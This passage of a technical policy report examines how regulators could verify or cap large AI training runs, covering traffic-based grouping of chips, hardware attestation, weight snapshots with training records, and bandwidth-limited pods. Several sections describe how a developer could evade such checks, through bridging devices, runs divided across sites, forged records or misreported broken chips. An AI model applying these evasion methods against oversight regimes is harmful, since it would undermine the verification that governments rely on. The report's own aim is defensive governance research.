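An inspector could instead draw lines only between chips that exchanged data. The three customers' chips would then form three groups, because their jobs don't need to exchange gradients with each other.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this on a commercial training platform. Researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong developed it to diagnose slow jobs. The platform's staff know which machines each customer rents, but not how many jobs the customer runs on them. Switches send a separate server records of which chips sent data to which others, when, and how much. LLMPrism puts any two chips that exchanged data into the same group.

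Chips in the same server also exchange data over internal links that bypass the switches, so the switches' traffic records can split one job into several pieces. LLMPrism merges pieces that occupy exactly the same set of servers. This would also merge two separate jobs that shared all their servers, so it can overstate the size of a run. The method is also harder to apply to 72-chip racks, where more of a job's traffic stays inside the rack and doesn't pass through the switches between racks.

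In a test on 2,880 chips, LLMPrism found 19 jobs from one minute of network traffic, and the researchers confirmed the result with the people who ran the jobs. This is good evidence that traffic can be used to tell jobs apart on a shared network, but the test covered an internal cluster where nobody was trying to hide anything.

The records have to come from the network that carries traffic between chips. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* describes a cluster with one network for that traffic, another for storage and a third for other communication between machines. Unrelated jobs may read from the same storage, so including storage traffic could put them all in one group.

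Grouping chips by their traffic also depends on how long the observer watches. In the INTELLECT-1 run, machines worked alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges. A one-minute sample would probably miss the exchange, so the machines would appear to be running separate jobs. A sample of several hours would catch it, but might also join unrelated jobs if the operator moved chips from one to another during that time. The observer would need records from both ends of the connection or from the link itself, and these are harder to get when the chips belong to different cloud providers.

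A run's layout can also change over time. During Beam's reinforcement learning, the developers resized the group of chips that updated the weights, using five different layouts without losing their progress. To total that group's FLOP, an inspector would have to know that all five layouts belonged to the same run. For each chip that updated the weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 others did inference, so roughly 1,600 to 2,100 of the run's 10,500 or so chips were updating weights. A map of only the heavy gradient traffic would leave out about four fifths of the chips.

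### Who can see the whole network

No single machine holds a full map of the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a server's main processor has information about its own ports, while network cards and switches have information only about the devices directly attached to them. Traffic records show somewhat more, because data passing through a switch carries the addresses of its sender and receiver, but an inspector would still need records from many switches to reconstruct a large job.

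Management software can give the operator a complete view. O'Gara and colleagues list three Nvidia products: NCCL, which handles communication between chips during a job; UFM, which manages networks; and DCGM, which monitors chips across a cluster. They doubt regulators could rely on such software without giving operators easy ways to tamper with it. Clusters also differ in their equipment and management tools, which makes a common requirement hard to write.

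UFM works with InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that no equivalent existed for Ethernet, so IBM built its own monitoring for its Ethernet cluster. Both Fairwater and the Beam cluster use Ethernet between racks. OpenAI and Microsoft also wrote their own monitoring program, Clustermapper, which tests every link every millisecond. An inspector could get a very good map of the network from it, but would have to trust the companies that wrote and ran it. Signed evidence from the chips would reduce the need for that trust.

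An inspector could also attach separate devices to the cables. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps that record samples of traffic at the level of chips, servers, racks or larger units. Both sides would check the taps, and seals would show if someone had tampered with them. Placing taps further from the chips would require fewer of them but reveal less.

The location of the taps determines which of the two errors they can correct. Taps inside the data centre could show that three customers' chips never communicate. Taps on the outside connections could show that two buildings regularly exchange large amounts of data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures everything entering and leaving a data centre, mainly to catch the results of undeclared work. It suggests internal taps as an additional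 defence because they could capture the numbers used in training. Developers most want to keep those numbers secret, but an inspector needs only the addresses, times and sizes of the transfers to group chips into jobs.

### Recognising training by its timing and volume

Even a correct group total includes inference and other work, so an inspector would also want to know which groups were training. Ordinary training produces unusually regular traffic, with the same chips exchanging the same amounts of data at fixed intervals, often gigabytes at a time. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) found that traffic was in a steady state more than 99% of the time in simulations of a 175-billion-parameter model, and 98.8% of the time in recordings of real training.

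Simple totals of the data passing through switches hide much of this pattern. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster for developing language models, reports that the cluster's switch counters could not separate one job's traffic from another's, and that reading them every 60 seconds smoothed out the short bursts typical of training.

Records of individual transfers work much better. Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrism on five training jobs of 1,024 chips each, whose setups they knew. The program classified each pair of chips as either exchanging gradients between replicas or passing results between layers of one replica. Gradient exchanges come at the end of a step and vary in size, while transfers between layers are more uniform. The program classified 96% of pairs correctly from one minute of traffic, and 100% after a correction using the rule that if chip A shares gradients with B,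 and B with C, then A must share them with C. It also reconstructed the timing of steps in a 1,024-chip job to within 0.3% of the job's own records.

These results show that an outside observer can learn a good deal about how a training job works. But the test included only training jobs, so it doesn't show that LLMPrism can tell training from inference or scientific computing.

Studies that do compare different kinds of work mostly come from smaller systems. Halawa, Díaz Redondo and Fernández Vilas (2023), in *Unsupervised KPIs-Based Clustering of Jobs in HPC Data Centers*, grouped jobs at one computing centre by their measurements, without labels for what the jobs were. Network traffic separated the jobs better than the other measurements, but the study wasn't specifically about AI. The 95% accuracy that Ansari cites for recognising AI training comes from data on MIT's Supercloud, a university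 system. Those classifiers didn't rely on network traffic alone, and a classifier that did might be less accurate. Ansari adds that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across providers.

Some of this should carry over to frontier runs, because the regular pattern comes from synchronous training and large jobs also need to synchronise. A fault in one machine can slow tens of thousands of chips at the same moment, which might help an observer tell which chips belong to the same job.

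The accuracy figures are less likely to carry over. A university cluster runs many small jobs, so 95% accuracy there is weak evidence about a site with one or two very large ones, where a single mistake could miss the only run that matters. The hardware also differs, which can lower accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from individual chips instead of network traffic and reached 98.2% accuracy on machines with up to eight chips. Its classifiers trained on one type of data-centre chip stayed above 90% on the other types, but those trained on consumer chips often fell below 50% on data-centre chips.

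Frontier networks can also divide traffic in ways older tests didn't cover. In the design that Araujo and colleagues describe, each connection spreads its data over a hundred or more paths. One switch therefore carries only a small part of any transfer, and an observer would have to combine records from many switches. However, the system divides traffic equally among the planes, so complete records from one plane might be enough to estimate traffic on the others.

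An inspector could get better examples from the developers being monitored. Scher and Thiergart expect that training will be hard to recognise from outside measurements if a government is trying to hide it, but they think temporary access to a developer's code could make it feasible. With that access, the inspector would have correctly labelled measurements from the same chips and the same kind of work.

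Better recognition wouldn't fix the error with the two buildings, though, because the traffic inside each building would look like traffic from a separate, ordinary run.

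## Signed evidence of which chips worked together

A chip can use attestation to sign a statement about its identity or state with a key held in its hardware. Outsiders can then check which chip made the statement and whether anyone has changed it, so an inspector depends less on the operator's network records.

### What one chip can prove

Cloud companies already use attestation for confidential computing, which lets customers run programs on a computer whose owner can't read or alter the work. Before sending any data, a customer wants proof that the chip is genuine and runs the manufacturer's firmware. Nvidia publishes few details of how its H100 provides this proof. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the procedure by intercepting messages between the chip and its software:

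1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it. Further certificates link this one to Nvidia's own root certificate.
2. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware and takes measurements of it. A measurement is a hash, a short number calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip combines these measurements with its secret key to make a second key, the attestation key.
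3. The verifier, a program in a protected part of the server's main processor, collects the certificates. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the software that delivered the others, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them.
4. The chip sends a report containing 64 records of measurements, signed with the attestation key.
5. The verifier downloads the correct values from Nvidia and compares them. If any value differs, the chip fails the check.

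A passing report shows that a genuine H100 is running approved firmware, but not how much the chip has computed or which other chips it has worked with. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could also sign readings from a FLOP meter. This would need a new kind of meter, because users can reset the performance counters on current chips.

The procedure also depends on Nvidia for the certificates, the revocation list and the correct values. A cloud customer may accept that, but a government checking chips in a rival country might want to see for itself how the security parts work.

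### What a group of chips could sign

If every chip signs only for itself, an inspector gets thousands of honest reports with nothing to connect them. O'Gara and colleagues describe most of the missing parts: chips would check each other's identities before exchanging data, and would encrypt whatever they send. A system that combined these parts with signed meters could work like this:

1. At the start of a job, each chip proves its identity and the state of its firmware to the other members, or to a coordinator acting for them.
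2. Only members receive the job's encryption key. Outsiders can't read the data, and members reject any data that nobody protected with the key.
3. Each chip counts the FLOP it does while it holds the key.
4. Each chip signs its count, together with the job's number, a hash of the training program and a hash of the list of members.
5. The verifier checks that every listed chip has signed and that all the lists match, then adds up the counts.

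This would correct one of the errors of a network map, which in the earlier example made three customers' models look like one run of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. With three keys there would be three member lists, so the verifier would find three totals of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP each. A customer also couldn't leave out a chip by handing over 7,999 statements instead of 8,000, because the other chips' statements would still list it.

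Keys are harder to manage in a large group. Gu and colleagues expect protected transfers to need a separate key for each pair of chips. A rack of 72 chips has 2,556 pairs, while a cluster of 24,000 has 288 million. Most chips in a job communicate directly with only some of the others, so they wouldn't need every key. A single key for the whole job would be simpler, but anyone who compromised one chip could pass that key to chips outside the group.

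O'Gara and colleagues mention random identity checks as a less secure alternative for chips that can't encrypt their links. They also discuss using the same keys to cap cluster size, which is a separate policy from measuring it.

### What chip makers offer in 2026

The H100 is poorly suited to producing signed evidence of which chips worked together. At first, Nvidia's software let a customer use only one H100 in each protected environment. A later mode allows several, but Gu and colleagues report that data still travels between them unencrypted because Nvidia was concerned about speed. The H100's memory is also unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

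The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt the NVLink connections between chips. Confidential computing supports work on several chips at once, according to tests published since Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet do so. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight B200 chips with and without the protection. With it, each step took 11–13% longer in 16-bit arithmetic. One model took 24% longer in 8-bit arithmetic, where steps are shorter and encrypted traffic makes up a larger share of each. The arithmetic itself ran at full speed, so the whole delay came from encrypting traffic between chips. A slowdown of 11–13% would add 11 to 13 days to the 97-day run described earlier.

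Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures, and they tested only speed, not security. They also used a single server, whereas a frontier run needs thousands. In confidential mode, the B200 can't send data directly to the network. The data must pass through the main processors at both ends, over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes (80 gigabits) a second per chip. At that speed, the rack in the earlier example would need at least 0.4 seconds to send its 288 gigabytes of gradients, instead of 0.08.

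Intel and AMD, which make the main processors that Nvidia's scheme relies on, are developing ways to remove this detour. Under a shared standard, a chip and a network card could join the protected environment and exchange data directly. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained initial support for parts of this in February 2026.

VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection among the 72 AI chips and 36 main processors in its rack. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, a protected area where even the machine's owner can't read or alter the work. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

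A cluster of 30,000 chips would have 417 such racks, which still have to be linked to one another. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at Nvidia, announced a conference talk in June on attesting a rack as one system and on a version for several machines. One of the difficulties they list is binding separate parts together to prevent relay and substitution attacks. In a relay attack, a genuine device elsewhere answers for the one the verifier means to check. In a substitution attack, someone swaps one part for another. Either attack could put the wrong chips on a member list.

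Rack attestation is designed to assure customers that a rack is genuine and unaltered. A regulator would also need the signed meters and job records described above.

### What is broken or unprotected

Gu and colleagues found several gaps in the H100's protection and reported them to Nvidia. The chip and its driver encrypt their commands but leave most of the accompanying bookkeeping readable, and someone who controlled the server could use it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time a transfer takes can reveal its size. Much of Nvidia's software is closed, so they could not determine whether it protects every path. None of these gaps would let someone forge an attestation report.

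The server's main processor is a more serious weakness, because the verifier runs there. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on flaws in the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors, and warn that an attacker who compromised that environment would undermine the AI chip's protection too. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, but Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly found new ways to extract secrets from Intel's older SGX technology or disrupt the work it protected.

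Confidential computing is also designed for a different threat from the one a regulator faces. It protects a customer's work from whoever runs the computer while that work is running. A regulator has to rely on a chip that a possible cheat may have owned for years, with time and equipment to attack it. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's security model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its connections.

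### The chips left out

Even perfect attestation can leave out some of a developer's chips. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and submits an accurate signed statement from a group of 5,000. The statement doesn't cover the other 5,000, which may have been idle, trained another model, or trained the same model in a second group with its own key.

An inspector with a list of all the developer's chips could require the developer to account for every FLOP. If one chip's meter has advanced by 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP and its signed jobs add up to 2 × 10^21, the developer has to explain the other 1.3 × 10^21. This accounting would catch missing chips and missing jobs. Ansari describes a proposal that would use this kind of accounting to prove that certain operations did not happen.

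It would not catch a divided run, though. The two buildings in the earlier example, with 12,000 chips each, trained one model together for 125 days. Each building could produce a complete and accurate signed statement of 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector also needs evidence that both groups of chips were working on the same model.

### Snapshots and training records

A model's weights can provide evidence of which chips worked together, because every training update changes them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes verifying limits on training by having chips keep occasional copies of the weights and requiring the developer to explain where those weights came from.

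1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly stops its work, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage, and records a hash of the copy. The developer can't prepare fake weights because the timing is unpredictable.
2. The developer keeps a training record for every run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model, called checkpoints, saved at regular intervals.
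3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the original snapshot and a training record that leads to it.
5. The inspector repeats a few short stretches of the training, starting from one checkpoint and using the recorded data, and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint. It won't be identical, because small rounding differences build up.

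The weights at the start of every run must come from a known random-number generator and a short seed. This rule prevents a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. The second part would start from trained weights, which no seed could have produced, so the developer would have to report it as a continuation of the first. The same would apply to a model made by merging separately trained parts.

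Shavit doesn't rely on signatures alone. He writes that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation, but that most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could find. The inspector doesn't have to examine every chip either. If a share q of an owner's chips took part in a run, and each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, then the number of chips s needed to find a snapshot from its last T days with probability p is

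s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × T)))

If the two buildings belong to a company with 100,000 chips, q is 0.24. With Shavit's figures of one snapshot every ten days per chip, a 30-day period and a 90% chance of success, the formula gives nine chips.

### Two buildings with one model

Suppose the model in the two buildings has a trillion parameters and trains on 17 trillion tokens, using about 10^26 FLOP in total. Each building trains alone for an hour, then the two exchange updates and take the plain average. The developer claims these are two separate runs of 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP and submits a training record for each.

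An inspector finds a snapshot on a chip in building A and asks for that building's record. The inspector then repeats one hour of training from the checkpoint saved at 2 p.m., using the data listed for building A. A single weight shows what happens:

| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at 2 p.m. | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After an hour of training alone | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| After the exchange at 3 p.m. | 0.93 | 0.93 |

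The inspector's calculation gives about 0.90, but the record shows 0.93 at 3 p.m. Nothing in building A's data accounts for the difference. Similar gaps appear across the trillion weights, and they should be much larger than rounding errors because building B contributed half of the update. To explain them, the developer has to produce building B's data for that hour. The same is true of all the other hours, so a record that accounts for building A's weights also covers the training in building B.

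Building B's record provides a simpler check. At 3 p.m. it must contain the same trillion weights as building A's, and two unrelated runs would never produce the same weights. An inspector could compare the hashes of the two checkpoints without repeating any training.

This works no matter who owns the buildings, and an inspector who has sampled only building A will still learn that another group contributed. It also works when the buildings rarely exchange updates, which is when network evidence is weakest.

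### The cost of checking

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspector can realistically repeat only short stretches. Repeating one hour of work from both buildings would take 24,000 chip-hours, which is a day on a neutral cluster of 1,000 H100s and 1/3,000 of the run's compute. Thirty such checks would take a month and 1% of the compute. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%.

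Frequent checkpoints shorten each check but take up more storage. The optimiser keeps two running averages along with each weight, so at 32 bits per number a full checkpoint for one building takes 12 terabytes. Hourly checkpoints from both buildings would fill 72 petabytes over 125 days. Daily ones would fill 3 petabytes, but the neutral cluster would then need 24 days to check the training between two checkpoints.

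Snapshots also slow down training, because a stopped chip can hold up the others. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a building with 12,000 chips would have one every 72 seconds. Copying 10 gigabytes of weights at the encrypted speed that Asad and Grunseid measured would take about a second. If all the chips in the building waited each time, they would lose about 1.4% of their time.

Inspectors would also have to visit the chips or have them sent to a neutral site. To detect a run divided among many owners, Shavit suggests treating all the world's owners as one pool. He calculated that finding any run of about 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number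 of inspections rises with the number of chips and falls with the size of the run, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need about a tenth as many.

A snapshot shows only the training that has already happened, so one taken before the run reaches the legal threshold cannot prove a violation. Shavit's calculation therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the legal threshold, though an inspector can compensate by setting the detection threshold at half the legal one.

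### How far developers could fake a record

The main uncertainty is whether a developer could invent a false record that passes the checks. Shavit's method builds on proof-of-learning, a technique for proving ownership of a model, and researchers later found ways to fool the original version. Shavit's problem is harder because a cheating developer knows the true training history and may be willing to use more compute to fake a record than the run itself took. He suggests requiring developers to commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what weights the snapshots will capture. No one had a provably secure protocol when he wrote, and in 2026 Ansari still rated the approach as requiring R&D.

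Committing to the training data in advance doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because the model writes much of that data during the run. The chips that generate the model's attempts could still take memory snapshots, which would show which model each chip was running. But a chip serving the same model to customers would hold the same weights, so the snapshots wouldn't show which FLOP belonged to the run.

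The firmware also needs a way to determine when to take a snapshot. Companies use AI chips for climate models and other scientific work too, and it is hard to identify automatically which numbers in a chip's memory are a model's weights. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until researchers solve this. Many of the chips already sold may also lack the necessary security features.

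### Bridges, ordinary networks and broken chips

O'Gara and colleagues describe how a few compromised devices could defeat encrypted links by carrying the averaged updates between two groups of chips that are supposed to be separate. This takes much less effort than compromising every chip, and low-communication training reduces the data that the devices have to carry.

Signed statements may not show that groups of chips worked together, even if the developer tampers with nothing. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the groups communicate only through the syncer, so they could all sign accurate statements without needing a shared key. Cooperative developers could sign a joint statement for several sites, which would be good evidence that the sites worked together, but the absence of a joint statement is no evidence that they didn't.

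Snapshots are more reliable in both cases. Updates from the other group change the weights on every chip that receives them, so hiding the connection would mean faking the logs of thousands of chips or inventing a convincing training record.

Broken chips are a more ordinary problem. At the rate of hardware interruptions Meta reported for training Llama 3.1, the 24,000 chips would have about 1,100 failures in 125 days. If a failure means replacing the chip, a member list that nobody can change would soon be out of date. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question.

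A broken chip also can't sign its final count. If every chip signed an interim count each hour, the missing work would be at most about 1,100 chip-hours out of 72 million, which is too little to matter. The greater risk is that a developer reports working chips as broken and uses them elsewhere. Inspectors could ask to see the broken chips, and Shavit suggests an investigation if an owner reports losing a large number.

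### Keeping a developer's secrets

Shavit's training records contain the weights, the data and the settings, which are nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could speed up an AI race by letting developers learn from their rivals' breakthroughs, and that even the fear of leaks could make developers hurry. Armed forces would have further reasons to refuse. Governments could also misuse the access. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which gave its agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls, but concerns about privacy and security kept it from wide use.

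Shavit's proposal deals with much of this by limiting what leaves the developer's control. The developer would at first submit only hashes. The checks would run on a neutral cluster with no outside connections, and the inspector would learn only whether the record passed. Both sides would have to trust this cluster, and its hardware would need to be close enough to the developer's to reproduce the training. Shavit expects the cluster to be hard to maintain.

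With confidential computing, the developer's own chips could do the checking instead. They would run the auditor's program in a protected environment and release only its signed result. This would protect the developer's secrets well, but the auditor would have to trust chips in the developer's possession, and a determined owner might be able to break their protection.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design by Petrie and colleagues that Ansari summarises, would put an extra processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. All data to and from the chip would pass through this processor. It could count FLOP without counting any twice, record hashes of the training data, and sign claims about the training. Breaking the seal would erase the processor's secrets. The designers recommend open-source security components so that both sides can inspect them. Ansari notes that nobody has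 published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

A group's member list and FLOP counts reveal fairly little, mainly how large a run was and when it took place. Developers often have to report the size of runs above a legal threshold anyway. The privacy objection is stronger for small users. Under Shavit's scheme, if an inspector sampled a university's chips, the university would need a full training record for even a small model, because a snapshot alone can't show the size of the run. O'Gara and colleagues propose monitoring only the most powerful hardware, but that doesn't help a small user who rents the same chips as a frontier developer.

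The sealed processor could spare small users this burden by signing a claim that a job stayed below a limit, without revealing anything else about the job. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years.

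## Limits on cluster size, memory and outside bandwidth

A regulator could use snapshots and training records to show that chips in two buildings trained one model, but only after some of the training had happened. It could instead try to make large joint runs impractical. If chips had to stay in small groups that could exchange very little data with each other, nobody could finish a very large run in a reasonable time, because each group can do only a limited amount of computing. The hard part is leaving enough bandwidth for everything else people do with AI chips.

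### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set" in the same 2024 report that described offline licensing. As O'Gara and colleagues explain it, each chip belongs to one pod, a group of chips allowed to connect to each other. A chip exchanges data at high speed inside its pod and only very slowly with anything outside. A root of trust, the protected circuit that a chip's other security checks depend on, tests for changed firmware or extra chips. If it finds either, the chip stops working.

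Repairs are a problem for this design. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, a pod of 128 H100s would have a hardware failure about every 16 days. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether an owner could replace a broken chip without gaining a way to add new ones.

They also describe an adjustable cap, which uses the identity checks between chips discussed earlier. Each chip accepts only a set number of partners, which a regulator can raise or lower with a signed message. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a stricter version, in which two chips can communicate only if a "governor" has given explicit permission. The permission could require signatures from several governors, so that governments share control.

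A cap on cluster size has to apply to the whole group, because limiting each chip's partners does not by itself limit how many chips can work together. In ring all-reduce, a common way of averaging gradients, each chip exchanges data only with its two neighbours and the results travel around the ring, so thousands of chips could take part. One way to enforce the cap is to refuse the group's encryption key to any chip beyond the limit.

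Either design also needs a limit on how much data can leave the group. Rahman writes that a fixed set would block the exchanges that DiLoCo depends on, because it restricts high-bandwidth communication to approved pods. But Covenant-72B's participants uploaded an average of 13 megabits a second, so an outside link of 1 gigabit a second would have been 75 times faster than necessary. A fixed set would stop such a run only if its outside link were much slower than an ordinary home connection.

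The limit could be built into the chip or into the equipment around it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes slow cables and physical separation between pods as the quicker option, but they work only if nobody at the data centre changes them. Limits inside the chip would take several years to develop but would be harder to remove.

The network card is a possible compromise. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the card sits on the main path for data between chips in different servers. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card has programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon already uses network cards to keep its cloud customers' work separate. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that data could also travel through a server's main processor, so a manufacturer might have to slow that route too.

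### Pods with a slow outside link

Scher and Thiergart worked out a version that needs no new AI chips. A data centre would divide its chips into pods and connect the pods through equipment with a physical switch. The switch would set a pod's outside link to either a normal speed of perhaps 400 gigabits a second or only about 1 megabit a second. Inspectors could check the switch with visits and cameras, without seeing anyone's code, weights or data.

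The proposal relies on text being tiny compared with a model's weights. To illustrate this, they used Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and which Meta trained mostly with one replica on every 128 H100s:

1. In ordinary training, each pod sends and receives about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.
2. When the same pod runs the finished model for customers, it can read roughly 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second. It writes about 8,000 tokens a second, or 17 kilobytes.
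3. Low-communication training narrows the gap. If replicas exchange updates a hundred times less often, and each update is a hundred times smaller, a pod needs about 13 megabytes a second.
4. A cap of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) a second leaves room for the text and is about a hundred times too slow for the training.

The same cap is even more effective against splitting a model's layers between pods. Scher and Thiergart consider a model that represents each token by 5,000 numbers of 16 bits. A link of 1 megabit a second could carry 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

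### Whether training would take 100 times longer

When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, they had to estimate how much developers could reduce the traffic between replicas. Covenant-72B now provides a measured figure, since each replica uploaded about 2 GB, or 16 gigabits, per exchange. Suppose that replicas compute for 30 minutes between exchanges. For training to take a hundred times as long, each upload has to last 50 hours:

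16 × 10^9 bits ÷ 180,000 seconds ≈ 0.09 Mbit/s

This is about a tenth of the suggested cap. At 1 megabit a second, the upload would take 4.4 hours, so training would take nine times as long instead of a hundred times.

The cap slows training more for larger models. The table below assumes that each model's update compresses as well as Covenant-72B's and that replicas still exchange updates after 30 minutes of computing.

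| Parameters | Compressed update | Training time with a 1 Mbit/s cap | Cap for a hundredfold delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | 2 GB | 9 times as long | 0.09 Mbit/s |
| 405 billion | 11 GB | 49 times as long | 0.5 Mbit/s |
| 900 billion | 25 GB | 110 times as long | 1.1 Mbit/s |

A run of 10^26 FLOP would ideally train a model of about 900 billion parameters, so 1 megabit a second looks about right for that case. A developer could train the 72-billion-parameter model instead, but would have to use about 160 times the efficient amount of text. In Rahman's simulations, a run with only 51 times the efficient amount wastes almost four fifths of its effective compute.

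The calculation also leaves out downloads. The 37 GB that a Covenant-72B participant might download in one exchange would take more than three days at 1 megabit a second, which alone would make training about 160 times as long. Scher and Thiergart assume that the developer avoids this by merging the updates on a central server outside the capped pods, so that a pod receives no more than it sends. But a merged update changes many more weights than a single replica's update, so the server would have to compress it again, losing some more information.

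On the other hand, the developer doesn't have to keep exchanging updates every 30 minutes. If the replicas of the 72-billion-parameter model computed for 4.4 hours at a time, a 1-megabit link could carry each upload while they worked, and the cap would cause no delay at all. At Covenant-72B's pace, that means about 400 steps between exchanges instead of 45. (A pod of 128 H100s is about seven times as fast as a Covenant-72B participant, so it would need larger batches to keep to that number.)

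It isn't clear how much this would harm the model. The first DiLoCo experiments worked well with 500 steps between synchronisations, but on a model of 150 million parameters. Scher and Thiergart cite a later test with 1.1 billion parameters, in which 125 steps gave slightly worse results than ordinary training and 500 steps gave worse results still. Under Rahman's penalty for rare synchronisation, a run training a model of 250 billion parameters would get the benefit of 92% of its compute at 45 steps and 87% at 400. If that is roughly right, the developer would lose a few per cent of the compute to the cap instead of facing a ninefold delay.

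With a cap of 0.09 megabits a second, the replicas would have to train alone for 50 hours, or about 4,500 steps, to avoid waiting. This is several times longer than the intervals in the published experiments, so the lower cap is much safer for a regulator, though also much harder on customers.

### What a capped pod could still do

At 0.09 megabits a second and 17 bits per token, a pod could receive about 5,300 tokens a second and send the same number. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the chips could write 8,000 tokens a second and read 40,000. A service that writes long answers to short questions would run at about two thirds of its normal speed, and one that summarises long documents at about an eighth. Scher and Thiergart think text would compress to less than one bit per token, in which case even the lower cap would be enough. However, they extrapolated the speeds from a 16-chip system,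 and a larger pod may process more text per chip.

Pictures, sound and video are harder to fit within the bandwidth limit. A one-megabyte picture would take up the pod's whole outgoing link for about a minute and a half. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many pods to text and allowing a few others more bandwidth under closer supervision. They also suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, so that a model could take pictures as input but output only text.

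The customer's model also has to be loaded into the pod. At 1 megabit a second, loading Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days, and at 0.09 megabits a second it would take more than two years. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator switch to the fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. They leave the details to later work.

Under a hundredfold delay, replicas that compute for 30 minutes would exchange updates about every 50 hours. Opening the fast link every 48 hours would let them exchange full, uncompressed updates slightly more often. The regulator would have to control what passed while the link was open, for example by letting in only files that the operator had declared and letting nothing out.

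Some of the inference that the cap permits may be part of training. A model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning fit through the link as easily as its answers to customers. Scher and Thiergart raise the same problem for synthetic data, noting that interconnect limits might hardly slow training if generating data came to take up most of the compute used in training. The pods would still need new weights from time to time, so the rules for the fast link would matter here too.

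Such a cap can work only if the pods are small, because inference traffic grows with the number of chips, while a replica sends one update however many chips it uses. Suppose a regulator allowed each of the three companies in the earlier examples to run 10,000 H100s as one cluster, with the same outside bandwidth per chip as a 128-chip pod at 1 megabit a second. Each company would have 78 megabits a second, enough to upload a 25 GB update in about 42 minutes, and the three could train a model of 900 billion parameters together with little delay. To stop them, the regulator would have to cut the bandwidth far below what their customers need or break the clusters into pods.

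Breaking up the clusters would prevent a lot of legitimate training. A single pod of 128 H100s, at 40% of its rated speed, would take about seven and a half months to do 10^24 FLOP and more than six years to do 10^25. Climate models and other scientific work can also need fast links between many chips. O'Gara and colleagues list how to protect such users as an open question.

A developer with permission to train a large model would need an exemption from the cap, which is easier to give if the cap is adjustable. The regulator would then have to check that the exempted chips trained only the approved model, which requires the evidence of run totals that the cap was meant to replace.

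### Chips already in use

Limits built into chips wouldn't affect the millions already sold. Rahman notes that manufacturers can add a fixed set to existing chips only if the chips already have suitable firmware, so the gap would last as long as people kept using the old hardware. Low-communication methods can also combine old and new chips in one run. Ansari counts hardware enforcement among the least mature mechanisms for governing compute, and the estimates that metered chips would take several years to develop and get into sufficient use also apply here.

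Scher and Thiergart propose pods that could use existing chips, and they think the equipment could be ready in less than two years. But inspectors would need regular access to the data centre and would have to make sure that no pod had a hidden connection. A small radio device with the speed of a 5G phone could carry about 500 megabits a second, so the proposal mentions putting each pod inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

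Ordinary slow cables wouldn't limit bandwidth enough, because standard Ethernet cables carry at least 1 gigabit a second. The arrangement is also easy to reverse, which makes it simple to relax the rules if large training runs become safer, but a government that left an agreement could have its full clusters working again soon afterwards.

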